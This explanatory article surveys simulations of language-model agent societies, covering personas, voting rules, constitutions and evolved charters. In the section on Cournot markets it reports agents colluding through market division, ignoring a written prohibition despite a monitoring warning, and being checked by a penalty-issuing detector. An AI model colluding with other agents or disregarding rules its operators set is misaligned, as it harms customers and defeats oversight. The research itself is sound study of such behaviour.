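# Simulating societies of language-model agents under different voting rules and constitutions

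## What these simulations are and what they are meant to show

A simulated society of language-model agents is a computer program in which artificial characters live under a common set of rules. Each character is a language-model agent, a program that repeatedly prompts a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) for the character's next action, based on a role, a memory and a description of the character's surroundings. Researchers give the characters something to decide together, such as a budget, a leader or a law. They then run the same society under a different voting rule or constitution and compare the results. The method grew out of agent-based modelling, and shares its aims and several of its problems.

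### Simple rules, unplanned outcomes

An agent-based model simulates a population of simple actors, each following a rule that depends only on what is near it. The researcher runs the model to see what the actors' separate moves produce together, without programming the outcome for the population as a whole.

The classic case is Sugarscape, a simulation from Epstein and Axtell's *Growing Artificial Societies* (1996) in which agents live on a landscape scattered with sugar. Each agent has a range of vision, a metabolism and one movement rule, which is to look as far as it can, go to the richest spot it sees and eat the sugar there. Moving burns sugar, and an agent that runs out dies. When Epstein and Axtell introduced seasons, the agents began to migrate, though migration was not part of the movement rule. When they added a second good, spice, and let agents trade, a market formed.

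Kollman, Miller and Page (1997) brought politics into such simulations with *Political Institutions and Sorting in a Tiebout Model*. The economist Charles Tiebout had proposed in the 1950s that people "vote with their feet", moving to the town whose services suit them. Kollman and his co-authors asked which political institutions help this sorting. Miller and Page describe the set-up in their later textbook, *Complex Adaptive Systems* (2007). Every town takes a position on eleven yes-or-no issues, such as whether to allow smoking in public places. Every citizen has a randomly drawn weight for each issue, and the citizen's happiness is the sum of these weights over the town's choices. A town might decide each issue by referendum, or it might have parties that compete for votes with whole platforms. With parties, either the winner's platform takes effect or the town blends the platforms in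 proportion to votes. The citizens then move to whichever town they like best, the towns choose again, and after a fixed time the researchers add up everyone's happiness.

With a single town, referenda did best, followed by winner-take-all competition between two parties, proportional representation with several parties, and winner-take-all competition among more than two parties. With several towns, the order reversed completely, so referenda did worst.

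Miller and Page explain the reversal with a toy example. Two towns of three citizens each must choose red or green chile for the annual picnic. In each town two citizens prefer green, so majority rule gives green in both. The two who prefer red are unhappy but have nowhere better to go, so nobody moves. If one citizen moves at random, one town ends up evenly split and sooner or later serves red. The citizens then re-sort, four to the green town and two to the red, and all six get what they like. Referenda settle on the middle position so quickly that citizens stay in the first, bad arrangement. Party competition keeps changing a town's platform while its citizens disagree, which gives people a reason to leave, and the changes subside as the town's residents grow more alike. Miller and Page compare this to annealing, in which a smith heats metal to loosen its atoms and cools it slowly so that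 they line up.

The 1997 model, like the experiments that followed, keeps the same citizens, changes the institution and measures the outcome. Its ranking of institutions depended on the number of towns, which a simulation with only one town would not have shown. Results from the later experiments could likewise depend on settings that were never varied.

### What language models changed

A citizen in that model is a list of eleven numbers. It cannot misread a law, propose a twelfth issue or be persuaded by an argument. *Simulating Generative Social Agents via Theory-Informed Workflow Design* (2025) argues that agent-based modelling has advanced economics, epidemiology and the study of cities, but that its simplified rules miss much of the adaptability and diversity of real people. Language models offer a way around this limitation. Lu, Aleta and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent-Based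 Models for Complex Systems Research*, use the term "generative agent-based models" for simulations in which the researcher no longer writes the decision rule. Instead, the program sends a description of the situation and the character to a language model, and the agent does what comes back.

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) made the idea widely known. The researchers filled Smallville, a small video-game town, with 25 agents running on the model then behind ChatGPT. They described each agent in one paragraph of text. John Lin, for instance, keeps the pharmacy, loves his family and likes to discuss local politics with a colleague. The researchers planted the news that Sam Moore was running for mayor and that Isabella Rodriguez meant to give a Valentine's Day party. At first, only one agent knew each piece of news. When the researchers interviewed everyone after two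 days of game time, eight agents knew about Sam's candidacy and thirteen knew about the party. Isabella had invited twelve agents, and five came. Of the seven who stayed away, three cited other commitments, and four said they were interested but had made no plan to go. It is hard to say whether those four show a fault in the program or behave as real guests would.

Park and colleagues' main measure was believability. One hundred human evaluators ranked interview answers and placed the full system's above those that hired workers had written in character. That is a fine result for a game but weak support for a claim about elections, because a program can play a part more convincingly than a person without being accurate about what people do. The researchers also did not test any political institution in Smallville. They measured how far news of the candidacy travelled, but did not compare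 voting rules.

Replacing hand-written rules with language models also made agents' behaviour much harder to explain. Anyone can read Sugarscape's movement rule, and Kollman and his colleagues could trace their reversal to the pattern of migration. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) describes language-model agents as black boxes that risk obscuring the mechanisms a theory is about. Lu and colleagues report an example from Giordano De Marzo and co-workers, who gave agents random three-character strings for names and let them join an artificial social network one at a time and choose their contacts. The network grew a few enormous hubs because the model favoured certain strings, a preference nobody could have written into a hand-made rule by accident. Once the researchers reshuffled the names at every step, the network looked much more like those that standard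 models of network growth produce.

*Too Human to Model* (2025) goes further, arguing that language-model agents are often too vivid and too dependent on detailed context for the simplification that modelling requires. It recommends using them to extend the older methods, not replace them. It makes an exception for subjects in which plausible language matters. Debating a bill and drafting a constitution seem to be such subjects, which is a fair reason to try these agents on politics.

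### One turn of the loop

Almost all of these simulations follow the same cycle. Suppose seven agents must decide whether their village will tax itself to build a bridge.

The program first assembles a prompt for one agent. The prompt contains the agent's persona, which is a description of its character (for example, that he runs the ferry and would lose his living), along with the rules of the village, the state of the treasury, what the other agents have said so far, and some of the agent's memories. A long simulation produces more memories than a prompt can usefully hold, so the program has to choose among them. Park and colleagues scored each memory by adding three numbers, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, for recency, importance, and relevance to the matter at hand. Recency fell with every game hour since the program last retrieved the memory, and the language model had rated importance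 from 1 to 10. The highest-scoring memories went into the prompt.

The program then has to turn the model's text reply into an action. In *Artificial Institutions*, a study of simulated markets, Chupilkin (2026) asked for answers in a fixed format with labelled fields for the action, the price and the reasoning. If his program could not find a valid action, it recorded a pass. It also corrected infeasible moves. For example, if a buyer bid more than the good was worth to it, the program lowered the bid to that value. In the village, the program would likewise find the "no" in the ferryman's speech and record one vote against.

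When all seven have voted, ordinary code counts the votes under whatever rule is in force. If the tax passes, the program adds the money to the treasury, builds the bridge and records the event in every agent's memory. It then logs the prompts, answers, votes and outcomes, and starts the next round. The language model supplies only the answers, and the researcher wrote everything else, including who speaks first, what each agent can see, what a bridge costs and what happens after a tie.

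### Institutions, conditions and runs

Most of those choices belong to the institution, meaning the rules that determine who may act, what they may see and say, in what order, and how individual choices become a collective decision. Parliaments and auctions are both institutions in this sense. Chupilkin criticizes researchers for tending to treat such rules as background detail and credit the results to the model or the persona.

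To show how trading rules can affect outcomes, Chupilkin held the agents fixed and varied how they traded. Four buyers valued a good at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The best possible set of trades yields total gains of 120. In a call market, all eight submit sealed offers and the program matches the highest bids with the lowest asking prices. In bilateral bargaining, the program pairs buyers and sellers at random, each side names one price, and they trade only if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. Averaged over four models, the call market captured 88.6% of the possible gains and bilateral bargaining captured 56.4%. Three other kinds of market fell in between.

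Part of that gap comes from random pairing, which sometimes matches the buyer who values the good at 50 with the seller whose cost is 85. Even if every pair that could profit from a trade made one, the pairs would on average capture only about 84% of the possible gains. The rest of the gap comes from the prices the agents named.

A condition is one combination of settings, here one kind of market with one language model, so five markets and four models make twenty conditions. A run is one complete play-through. Chupilkin made ten runs for each condition, each with five rounds of trading. The fifty rounds in a condition are not independent, because the agents in a run see the history of their own earlier rounds, so he calculated his margins of error from whole runs.

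A seed is the number that fixes a run's random draws. With the same seed, the program pairs the same traders and breaks ties the same way, so a researcher can test two institutions under the same random draws. The seed doesn't fix the output of a commercial language model, and Chupilkin warns that exact reruns may come out differently if a provider changes the model or the systems that serve it. A seed could fix everything in a Sugarscape run, but in these simulations a researcher can learn very little from one run per condition, because the next run might turn out differently with nothing changed.

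### Why anyone wants such a laboratory

Researchers cannot assign constitutions to countries at random. A political scientist who wants to know what proportional representation does must compare countries that have it with countries that do not, and those countries also differ in wealth, religion, party history and much else. Worse, countries choose their constitutions, often in response to the conflicts the researcher wants to explain. Studying one country before and after a reform helps a little, but the reform usually coincides with a crisis or a change of government.

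Experiments on people avoid some of this but have other limits. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) traces the appeal of artificial agents to settings where real experiments are costly, slow or ethically constrained. Students can act as a legislature for an afternoon, but having them live under a bad constitution for ten years would be impractical, and no ethics board would allow it. Researchers can copy a simulated population a hundred times, change one clause of its constitution, and compare the results. Miller and Page called their own models a laboratory on the desktop. The phrase also suits language-model simulations, though early ones were expensive to run. Simulating two days in Smallville cost Park and colleagues thousands of dollars.

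The copying makes comparisons within the program valid. If two conditions differ only in the voting rule, and their results differ consistently over enough runs, then the voting rule caused the difference in that program. Whether it would have the same effect elsewhere is a question of external validity, the degree to which a result holds outside the setting in which it was found.

### Evidence about whom?

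Results from these simulations might apply to human societies or to groups of AI agents outside the simulation. When the target is human societies, the agents stand in for people, and the researcher hopes to learn something about real parliaments or town councils. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) covers only this kind of work, in which human-like agents interact and produce collective human outcomes. Groups of AI agents are also a target because companies already put such agents to work in teams, and someone has to decide how a team settles its disagreements.

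In a hypothetical study, a research group simulates a council of twelve agents, all running on the same language model, to compare majority voting with a rule that requires unanimity. Under the unanimity rule, the council agrees within two rounds of discussion in 48 of 50 runs, about as fast as under majority voting.

The invented council's quick agreement is weak evidence that real town councils should decide unanimously. The usual objection to unanimity is that one stubborn member can block a decision, and language models rarely hold out. In Smallville, an agent named Isabella who was planning a party rarely said no to suggestions, even when they didn't fit her character, such as a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event. Park and colleagues suspected that the cause was instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests helpfully. Lu and colleagues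 cite a similar gap between models and people in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other. An early model cooperated 65.4% of the time, compared with 37% for people in a survey of human experiments. The invented council may have agreed quickly because its members were incapable of holding out.

Suppose a firm plans to let twelve copies of that same model divide up its computing budget. The model's agreeableness ruins the result as evidence about people, but it is part of what the firm needs to know, because the experiment observed the same agents that will do the work. The firm should still ask whether the result would hold for a new version of the model or a task with real money in it, and whether twelve copies that agree so readily might agree on a bad budget. These are ordinary concerns about moving from a test to practice, while the reformer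 has the more basic concern of whether the experiment had the right kind of subject at all.

Some findings apply to both targets. The loss that random pairing causes in Chupilkin's market follows from the buyers' values and the sellers' costs, so it would be the same whoever did the trading. The further loss came from the prices his agents named, and it is evidence about how four language models behave under one set of instructions. Chupilkin does not treat his numbers as stable facts about human markets or about language models in general. He does hold that anyone who deploys such agents in an organisation is designing an institution for them, whether or not they think of it that way.

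## How agents are given characters, and what the characters change

Suppose a simulated village votes on whether to build a bridge. The agent playing the ferryman votes no because, according to its prompt, the bridge would end his livelihood. If the researcher replaces that detail with one about a daughter on the far bank, the agent may well vote yes, even though the village's rules are the same. Anyone who uses such agents to compare voting rules needs to know where these character details come from and how much of the result they account for.

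### Labels and invented lives

The shortest persona is a role label, such as fisherman or legislator, which takes one sentence to write. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) uses a neutral persona of roughly this kind for the ordinary voters in AgentElect, a simulation of a shared fishery, and gives fuller characters only to the leaders. A label describes no particular person, so a researcher can check little beyond whether the agent stays in role. The language model fills in whatever the label leaves out, such as how greedy or patient the fisherman is, and will tend to fill it in much the same way for every fisherman.

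An invented biography specifies more of an agent's character in advance. Smallville's characters had a paragraph each, and the legislators in *Democracy-in-Silico* (2025) have traumas, triggers and agendas. *A Simulation System Towards Solving Societal-Scale Manipulation* (Puelma Touzel, Sarangi and colleagues, 2024) produces biographies in bulk. Its program takes a set of personality trait scores, adds details such as a name, a gender and a goal, and has a language model write anecdotes from the character's past. The model condenses these into a life story, which the program adds to the agent's memory. The scores can be random or come from published survey data for the character's demographic group. Simulating a full day for 20 such agents cost only ten dollars. However, survey data can support only the scores, and nobody can check the anecdotes because the model invented them.

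### Concern for others as an angle

Social value orientation is a psychological measure of how much a person cares about other people's rewards compared with her own. It takes the form of an angle:

θ = arctan(w_others / w_own)

Here w_own is the weight she puts on her own reward, and w_others is the weight she puts on others' rewards. At 0° she cares only about herself, at 45° she counts both equally, and at 90° she cares only about others. A negative angle means she wants others to do badly.

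In *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011) estimate the weights from choices about money. A person answers six questions, each offering a range of ways to divide money between herself and someone else. They average what she takes and what she gives, subtract 50 (the centre of their scale) from each average, and use the remainders as the weights. Someone who takes 80 and gives 70 on average has remainders of 30 and 20. Her angle is arctan(20/30), or about 34°, which makes her prosocial.

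| Orientation | Angle | What the person wants |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | above 57.15° | to help others, even at her own expense |
| Prosocial | 22.45° to 57.15° | a good or fair result for both |
| Individualistic | −12.04° to 22.45° | a good result for herself, whatever happens to others |
| Competitive | below −12.04° | to come out ahead of others |

Each boundary is the midpoint between the scores of two ideal types, which is why the numbers aren't round. On these six questions, a perfectly consistent individualist can score as high as 7.82° and someone who always maximises the joint total can score as low as 37.09°, so the boundary between them is about 22.45°.

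The test takes a few minutes, and because real people have taken it, a persona built on it can be compared with human results. Of 46 people who took it twice, a week apart, 41 scored in the same band both times. Averaged over this test and two older ones, about 59% of the sample were prosocial, 35% individualistic and 3% competitive.

Faulkner and colleagues use the measurement as an instruction to their fishing leaders. The prompt defines the four orientations, then gives the leader an angle and the name of its band. One sample leader has an angle of 25.10° and the label "prosocial". The tangent of 25.10° is 0.47, so a leader that followed the number literally would give up a tonne of fish only if the others gained more than about 2.1 tonnes. A language model is unlikely to do this arithmetic, and its behaviour probably depends mostly on the label and definition. Many of the angles also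 fall outside the human scale. The program draws altruists' angles uniformly from 57.15° to 90°, and competitors' from −12.04° to −45°. On the original questions, a perfectly consistent altruist scores 61.39° and a perfectly consistent competitor −16.26°, so about 87% of each range is more extreme than those scores.

### Characters taken from real people

Researchers who want to draw conclusions about a real population usually base their personas on census or survey records. The simplest personas list a few demographic facts. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) compares personas that have seven such facts (country, age, gender, employment, income, education and marital status) with personas that also include the same person's answers to about 175 questions from SHARE, a European survey of people over fifty. Adding these answers costs little if another organization has already paid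 for the survey.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected 71 million posts by 10 million users of X and the Chinese platform Rednote for *SocioVerse*, and trained classifiers to estimate fifteen attributes of each user, including income, party and personality. For a simulated presidential election, they assembled agents so that the totals for each attribute matched the census and the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of voters. They could then compare the simulated vote in each state with the real one. Matching totals is a fairly weak check on the personas, because a population can have the right numbers of rich people and young people but far too many people who are both.

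The personas that take the most work to create are based on long interviews. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 Americans and had an AI interviewer question each of them for two hours about their lives and opinions. Each agent's prompt contains the whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average. To compare the agents with the people they copy, the researchers had participants answer the General Social Survey, a standard American questionnaire, twice, two weeks apart. Participants repeated 81% of their own answers, and their agents matched 69%. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the agents a normalised accuracy of 0.85. Agents given only demographic facts reached 0.71, and agents given a paragraph the participants had written about themselves reached 0.70.

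The April 2026 revision of *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* makes interviews look less important. Agents built from interviews reached 83% of people's own consistency, compared with 82% for agents built from survey answers, 86% for agents built from both, and 74% for agents given only demographics. When a good survey of the same people exists, a two-hour interview seems to add little.

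In Scientific American's *I Gave My Personality to an AI Agent. Here's What Happened Next*, Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, said only that an interview seems "enough to gather a sense of your attitudes". Behaviour is harder to predict. In the 2024 study, the participants also played five economic games with real money, including a public goods game, in which each player can pay into a common pot or let the others pay. Whether agents were given interviews, demographic facts or paragraphs the participants had written about themselves, their errors on these games were about the same size. Sharing a fishery or paying taxes for a bridge in a simulated village is much more like playing those games than answering a questionnaire, so the high survey scores are poor evidence of how the village's agents will behave.

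### What a few sentences do to a network

These checks compare one agent with one person, whereas Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, tested how changing only the personas affects a whole group. They turned respondents to the 2020 ANES into personas and put 500 of them on an imitation of Twitter for 5,000 steps, with ten seeds per setting. At each step an agent saw ten posts and could repost one, share a news headline or do nothing. After reposting, it could follow the post's author.

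The full persona contained three kinds of partisan statement: lists of people and groups the agent loved or hated, its party, and its vote in 2020. The researchers removed the lists first, then the party as well, and finally the vote too. They kept everything else, including the agent's ideology, such as "slightly liberal", and the issues it thought most important.

With the full persona, virtually no agent followed anyone from the other party. Removing the love-and-hate lists and the party label brought the share of Republican agents' ties that crossed party lines close to 21.5%, the share in a real network of American state legislators. Democratic agents came close to that figure only when the past vote was removed too. Removing the same statements from the public biographies that agents saw of one another changed little, so the division came mainly from each agent's own prompt.

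No version of the persona, including the trimmed one, matched every benchmark. Before the agents met, each of them rated both parties on a scale from 0 to 100. With the full persona, the gap between an agent's ratings of its own party and the other was 15 points wider than among the real respondents. Removing only the love-and-hate lists brought the gap to the human value but left the network as divided as before. Removing the party label as well made the network less divided but pushed the gap below the human value. The benchmarks are also loose, since state legislators are not typical Twitter users.

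Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the cause is salience. A survey records where a person stands on each question, but usually not how much she cares. Once her answer becomes a line in a prompt, the model always treats it as something to act on. Adding other details does not weaken this effect. When the researchers made half the agents love soccer and the other half hate it, political division stayed the same. As the political lines disappeared from the prompts, soccer began to divide the agents, though never as deeply as politics had. Layout can also matter. The researchers cite a finding from *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* that rewriting prose personas as bullet points can change cooperation rates by up to 76 percentage points.

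It also matters who writes the persona. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) made personas at four levels, each with more model-written text than the last. The first level used only census data, such as age, sex, race and state. At the second, a language model added facts such as income and occupation from fixed lists. At the third, it added political views and tastes, and at the fourth, it wrote a free description. The researchers generated about a million personas with six open models. They then had models vote as these personas in the presidential elections of 2016, 2020 and 2024 and answer 500 opinion-poll questions.

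The simulated election results moved further left of the real ones as the model wrote more of the persona. With Llama 3.1 70B as both author and voter, the free descriptions gave every state to the Democrats in 2024, when Donald Trump won 31 states. The plain census personas came closest to the real results. Part of the cause seems to be that the biographies grew more cheerful as the model wrote more. Words such as "proud", "family" and "community" were common, and hardship was notably absent. The direction can vary by model, since Yi-34B leaned clearly to the right. An electorate of proud, sociable and optimistic agents would probably back a public project more readily than a real electorate would, whatever the voting rule.

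### Deciding on a dam

*On the Democratic Society of LLM Agents* presents De CivAI, a platform whose agents have personalities, emotions and memories. Their society faces a flood, and they need to build a dam together. The dam would protect everyone behind it, including those who did not help build it, so each agent has a reason to leave the work to others. The agents talk, propose policies and vote. The experiments measure agreeableness, support for building the dam, and the effect of the democratic process on cooperation. The main finding is that democratic policy-making can significantly influence how willing the agents are to cooperate for the common good.

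Agreeableness is awkward to measure here because it is a standard personality trait that a persona may already include. If the persona describes an agent as agreeable, a high score partly reflects the prompt. The effect of the democratic process is better supported, provided that the same characters face the flood with and without it. Even then, the process combines conversation with voting, and the conversation alone might have persuaded them.

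### Variety, and results planted in advance

Researchers give such agents personalities mainly to prevent a false consensus. Agents that run on the same model share its leanings. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, 2026) reports that interaction among models can magnify individual biases, create new ones or even overturn individual preferences, and that these effects change with group size in ways that are hard to predict. Consensus also prevents a study from comparing voting rules, because when all the voters want the same thing, every ordinary rule picks it.

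Personas must produce the disagreements that real people have, and so far they do this badly. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, gave six models demographic personas and had them answer 100 questions from each of two American surveys. They treated each respondent's answers as a point in space and measured the distance from every real respondent to the nearest generated one and to the nearest other real one. They took the 95th percentile of each set of distances, which picks out people with few close matches, and divided the first by the second. A ratio of about 1 would mean that the generated respondents covered the population as well as a new sample of real people.

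The six models scored between 1.20 and 1.28 on one survey and between 1.28 and 1.37 on the other. A crude statistical baseline did better, scoring 1.16 and 1.25, even though it draws each answer separately and so mixes different people's opinions. However, the baseline was given the real totals for each question. Some models, including Llama 3.3 70B, produced too many typical profiles and left out the unusual ones. Stronger models and longer prompts helped in some cases but did not close the gap. This matters for voting experiments because people with odd combinations of views, such as a farmer who hates taxes and wants the dam, can cause two voting rules to produce different winners.

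The argument from diversity is sound within limits, but it is a much better reason to draw varied characters from real data than to write long biographies. Adding detail to the soccer fans did not make them less partisan, and the million model-written characters resembled the voters less as their descriptions grew longer.

The main objection to rich personas is that they can determine the result before the simulation starts. In AgentElect, groups with a permanent competitive leader exhausted the fishery in the first round of every run, with both GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The prompt had defined a competitive person as someone who tries to maximise her own outcome and minimise the other person's, and the leaders took between 40 and 65 of the 100 units caught, depending on the setting. Puelma Touzel and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated mayoral election in a fictional town.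 In one version, they made every voter indifferent to the environment and concerned only with steady work, and the candidate who promised jobs led from the first poll. People's behaviour follows their dispositions less closely. When Murphy and colleagues had 100 people play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the correlation between social value orientation and cooperation was only 0.239, which accounts for about 6% of the variation.

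This objection rules out conclusions about the trait itself. The collapse under competitive leaders is evidence that the models follow a persona, but hardly any evidence that competitive people ruin fisheries. Researchers can still draw conclusions about a rule if they test the same characters under each rule and the characters' traits don't predetermine the outcome. An individualistic leader left the outcome open. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the fishery under such a leader lasted to the end in 90% of runs when the prompt told agents to be honest, and in 20% when it allowed them to conceal and manipulate. Under a competitive leader, it never lasted to the end with either prompt, so a researcher who had tested only competitive leaders would have concluded that honesty makes no difference.

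Researchers can legitimately assign a trait if it is part of the set-up and not what the experiment measures. A prompt may make a ferryman poor and stubborn, but if it tells him to vote no, his vote records the researcher's decision. This is also why researchers are told not to write prompts that steer agents towards an expected result. They should repeat the comparison with a different mix of characters, because the rule that works better for a village of altruists may work worse for a village of individualists. Michailidis and colleagues add that researchers should publish the persona prompts word for word and remove their parts in turn to see which ones the result depends on.

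To support a claim about human societies, the mix of characters also has to resemble a real population. One of the four leaders in AgentElect's "balanced" slate is a competitor, compared with about 3% of the human sample, though candidates for office need not resemble the people who elect them. A firm that wants to know how its own agents will divide a computing budget has an easier task. If it plans to tell one agent to protect the research team's share and another to cut costs, the test should use those exact instructions, because they are the agents' real characters.

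## How a constitution is built into the program

A constitution has to govern every agent, unlike a persona, which goes into one agent's prompt. A researcher can write the constitution into all the prompts, build it into the code that runs the society, or set a number that represents its effects. A published summary may describe all three methods in the same words, although the methods support very different conclusions.

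### One rule, three versions

The charter in *Democracy-in-Silico* requires a supermajority for procedural changes. Suppose the seven villagers who argued over the bridge have the same rule, with a threshold of two thirds. Each villager may speak three times before a vote. Four of them want to hear less from the ferryman, so they move to lower the limit to one. Two thirds of seven is 4.67, so the four need a fifth vote.

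In one version of the program, this is a stated rule, meaning it exists only as text in the agents' prompts. The vote-counting code still passes any motion with a simple majority. The four may remember the charter and drop their motion, or they may vote for it, in which case the program shortens the debate. The researcher learns whether this model follows such a rule when the character it plays would rather not, but learns little about two-thirds thresholds, because the program never enforced one.

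An enforced rule is one that the program carries out whatever the agents say. Here the code checks whether a motion is procedural and, if so, requires five votes. Simple arithmetic shows that the motion fails with four, so the agents' response is more informative than the result. They might bargain for a fifth vote, give up, or submit the same change as an ordinary bill. Because they might relabel the change, something has to decide which motions count as procedural. If the researcher gives that job to a language model, the model's judgement becomes part of the institution.

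An effect is assumed when the experimenter writes an institution's consequence into the program as a parameter. In this version, whenever the charter is in force, the program rejects 60% of procedural motions at random instead of applying a threshold, or it adds 0.2 to the village's stability score. If the village with the charter then proves more stable, the experimenter has only recovered a number they put in. *Democracy-in-Silico* has parameters of this kind. It represents filibustering as a chance that a bill fails despite majority support, and it sets a "mediator strength" of 0.6. Such assumptions can still be useful for studying what follows from them, such as whether agents stop proposing changes once most of their motions fail, but the failures themselves are not a finding.

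### A prohibition with and without fines

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, compared a stated rule with an enforced one in a Cournot market, named after the nineteenth-century economist Antoine Augustin Cournot. Firms in such a market choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms sold two products, and each could make up to 100 units a round. Each firm had one product that it could make for $40 a unit and another that cost it $50, and what was cheap for one was dear for the other. The price of each product was

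P = 100 − Q/2

where Q is the two firms' combined output of it.

If each firm chooses the most profitable response to the other's output, it makes about 47 units of its cheap product and 27 of its expensive one, and earns about $1,444 a round. But if each firm makes 60 units of its own product and leaves the other product to its rival, it earns $1,800, an arrangement economists call market division. The firms in the experiment could not talk to each other, but they saw the market's history and kept notes between rounds, which is enough to arrive at market division without agreeing to it.

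The experiment had three conditions. In the first, the researchers prompted each firm to maximise its long-run profit and mentioned no rules. In the second, they added a "constitutional notice" that prohibited collusion, market division and restricting output to raise prices. It included a warning that the firms' decisions might be monitored, but nothing happened to a firm that ignored the notice.

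In the third condition, the program enforced a public set of rules. A detector that used fixed thresholds and no language model checked each round for patterns such as firms changing output in step, one firm dominating a product, or a firm specialising heavily. Offenders got a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, and as a last resort a suspension during which they could produce nothing. Two clean rounds earned a credit towards lighter penalties. The program could impose only penalties listed in the rules, and it logged every one it imposed. Each round, each firm received a notice stating its own status, the other firm's status and how to recover good standing.

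Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues wrote these rules in a grammar adapted from the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom. Each rule specifies who is bound, what they must do, under what conditions, and what happens "or else". The notice in the second condition had no "or else" that the program would carry out. For the enforced rules, the researchers give a condition for deterrence:

pS ≥ Δπ

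Here p is the probability that a violation leads to a penalty, S is the expected loss from the penalty, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. In the example above, dividing the market raises each firm's profit by about $356 a round, while the lowest fine is 35% of $1,800, or $630. A firm that cared only about profit would therefore stop colluding if it expected a fine in more than about 56% of rounds.

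The researchers measured collusion by comparing two quantities, concentration and specialisation, with their values under ordinary competition. Concentration is the sum of the firms' squared market shares for a product, which is 0.5 for an even split and 1 for a monopoly. Specialisation is how unevenly a firm divides its output between the two products (the standard deviation divided by the mean). The researchers combined the two into a scale from 0 to 4. A run scored 4, or "severe", if specialisation was more than 150% above its competitive level, if concentration was more than 80% above its competitive level, or if specialisation was more than 100% above and concentration more than 50% above.

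| | No rules | Prohibition in the prompt | Enforced public rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average on the 0–4 scale | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Average total profit per run | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

Each column covers 90 runs, 15 for each of six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Average collusion was lower under the enforced rules in all six pairings. If the rules had no effect, the chance of all six moving in the same direction would be 1 in 32. Under the written prohibition, average collusion fell from 3.20 to 2.40 with two copies of Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 with two copies of GPT-5 Mini.

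Most firms broke rules at first despite the threat of a fine, and the agents seem to have learned the rules largely through these violations. The program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that a written prohibition does not reliably bind agents that have a reason to break it. The comparison is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because fines were not the only difference between the conditions. The written notice banned specialising, then asked the firm to choose the quantities that maximised its own profit. It also did not tell a firm when it was in breach. Under the enforced rules, each firm got an update every round, with the advice to "diversify across commodities". A fourth condition with the same updates but no fines would show how much of the improvement came from the fines.

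It is also unclear whether customers gained anything. The detector penalised concentration and specialisation, and the collusion scale combines the same two quantities, so the fall from 50% to 5.6% shows that firms did less of what they were fined for. Lin and colleagues, whose 2024 experiment this one replicates, found that firms often settled at about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. That counts as severe collusion, since specialisation is more than three times the competitive level. But it puts 85 units of each product on the market, compared with about 73 under competition, so customers would pay $57.50 per unit instead of $63.33.

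The profits also suggest that, without rules, the average pair of firms made no more than ordinary competitors would. The two firms together earned what competitors would earn in about 28 rounds, and the runs probably lasted longer than that, since the prompts showed up to 30 rounds of history. I therefore think the experiment is good evidence that automatic penalties can change a specified pattern of behaviour in these three models, but weak evidence that the penalties protected anyone. Both points matter to a company that lets such models set its output. The experiment is very limited evidence about human cartels, whose members can fear prison.

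### A charter bred for one small world

Written rules can make a large difference even without penalties. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) searched automatically for the constitution that would work best in a small simulated world.

The simulation placed six agents, all running on the open model GPT-OSS-120B, on a 6 by 6 grid for 40 turns. One team of three had to collect 150 units of wood for a shelter, and the other needed 120 units of stone and 30 of gems for a market. Each agent saw only the squares around it and could take one action per turn, such as moving, gathering, depositing, sending a message, attacking or stealing. Every ten turns, a part of the program called the Overseer eliminated the agent that had deposited the least, so at most two agents could survive. The program enforced this rule directly, while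 the charter was a stated rule included in every agent's prompt.

Each run received a score:

S = max(0, 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C)

P is the share of the building work completed, V is the share of agents still alive at the end, and C measures how often agents attacked or stole. Since V could not exceed one third, the highest possible score was 0.6.

The search began with a hostile charter that instructed agents to sabotage opponents, hoard resources and put themselves first. In each of up to 30 rounds, the program chose an existing charter, usually a high-scoring one but sometimes one at random. It prompted a language model to improve the charter, given its text, score, completion rate and conflict rate. It then tested the new charter in two runs and kept it if it scored well enough or added variety. Three populations of ten charters evolved separately, and every five rounds the program copied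 the best fifth of each to the next. This let good ideas spread while making the whole search less likely to get stuck on one bad idea.

Kumar and colleagues compared the winner with three charters: the hostile one, one based on the principles "helpful, harmless and honest", and one that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote in a single attempt. They averaged ten runs for each.

| Charter | Score | Building work completed | Actions spent on messages and gifts |
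|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 0.000 | 26% | 10.2% |
| Helpful, harmless, honest | 0.249 | 30% | 62.2% |
| Written by Claude | 0.332 | 51% | 54.7% |
| Evolved | 0.556 | 91% | 0.9% |

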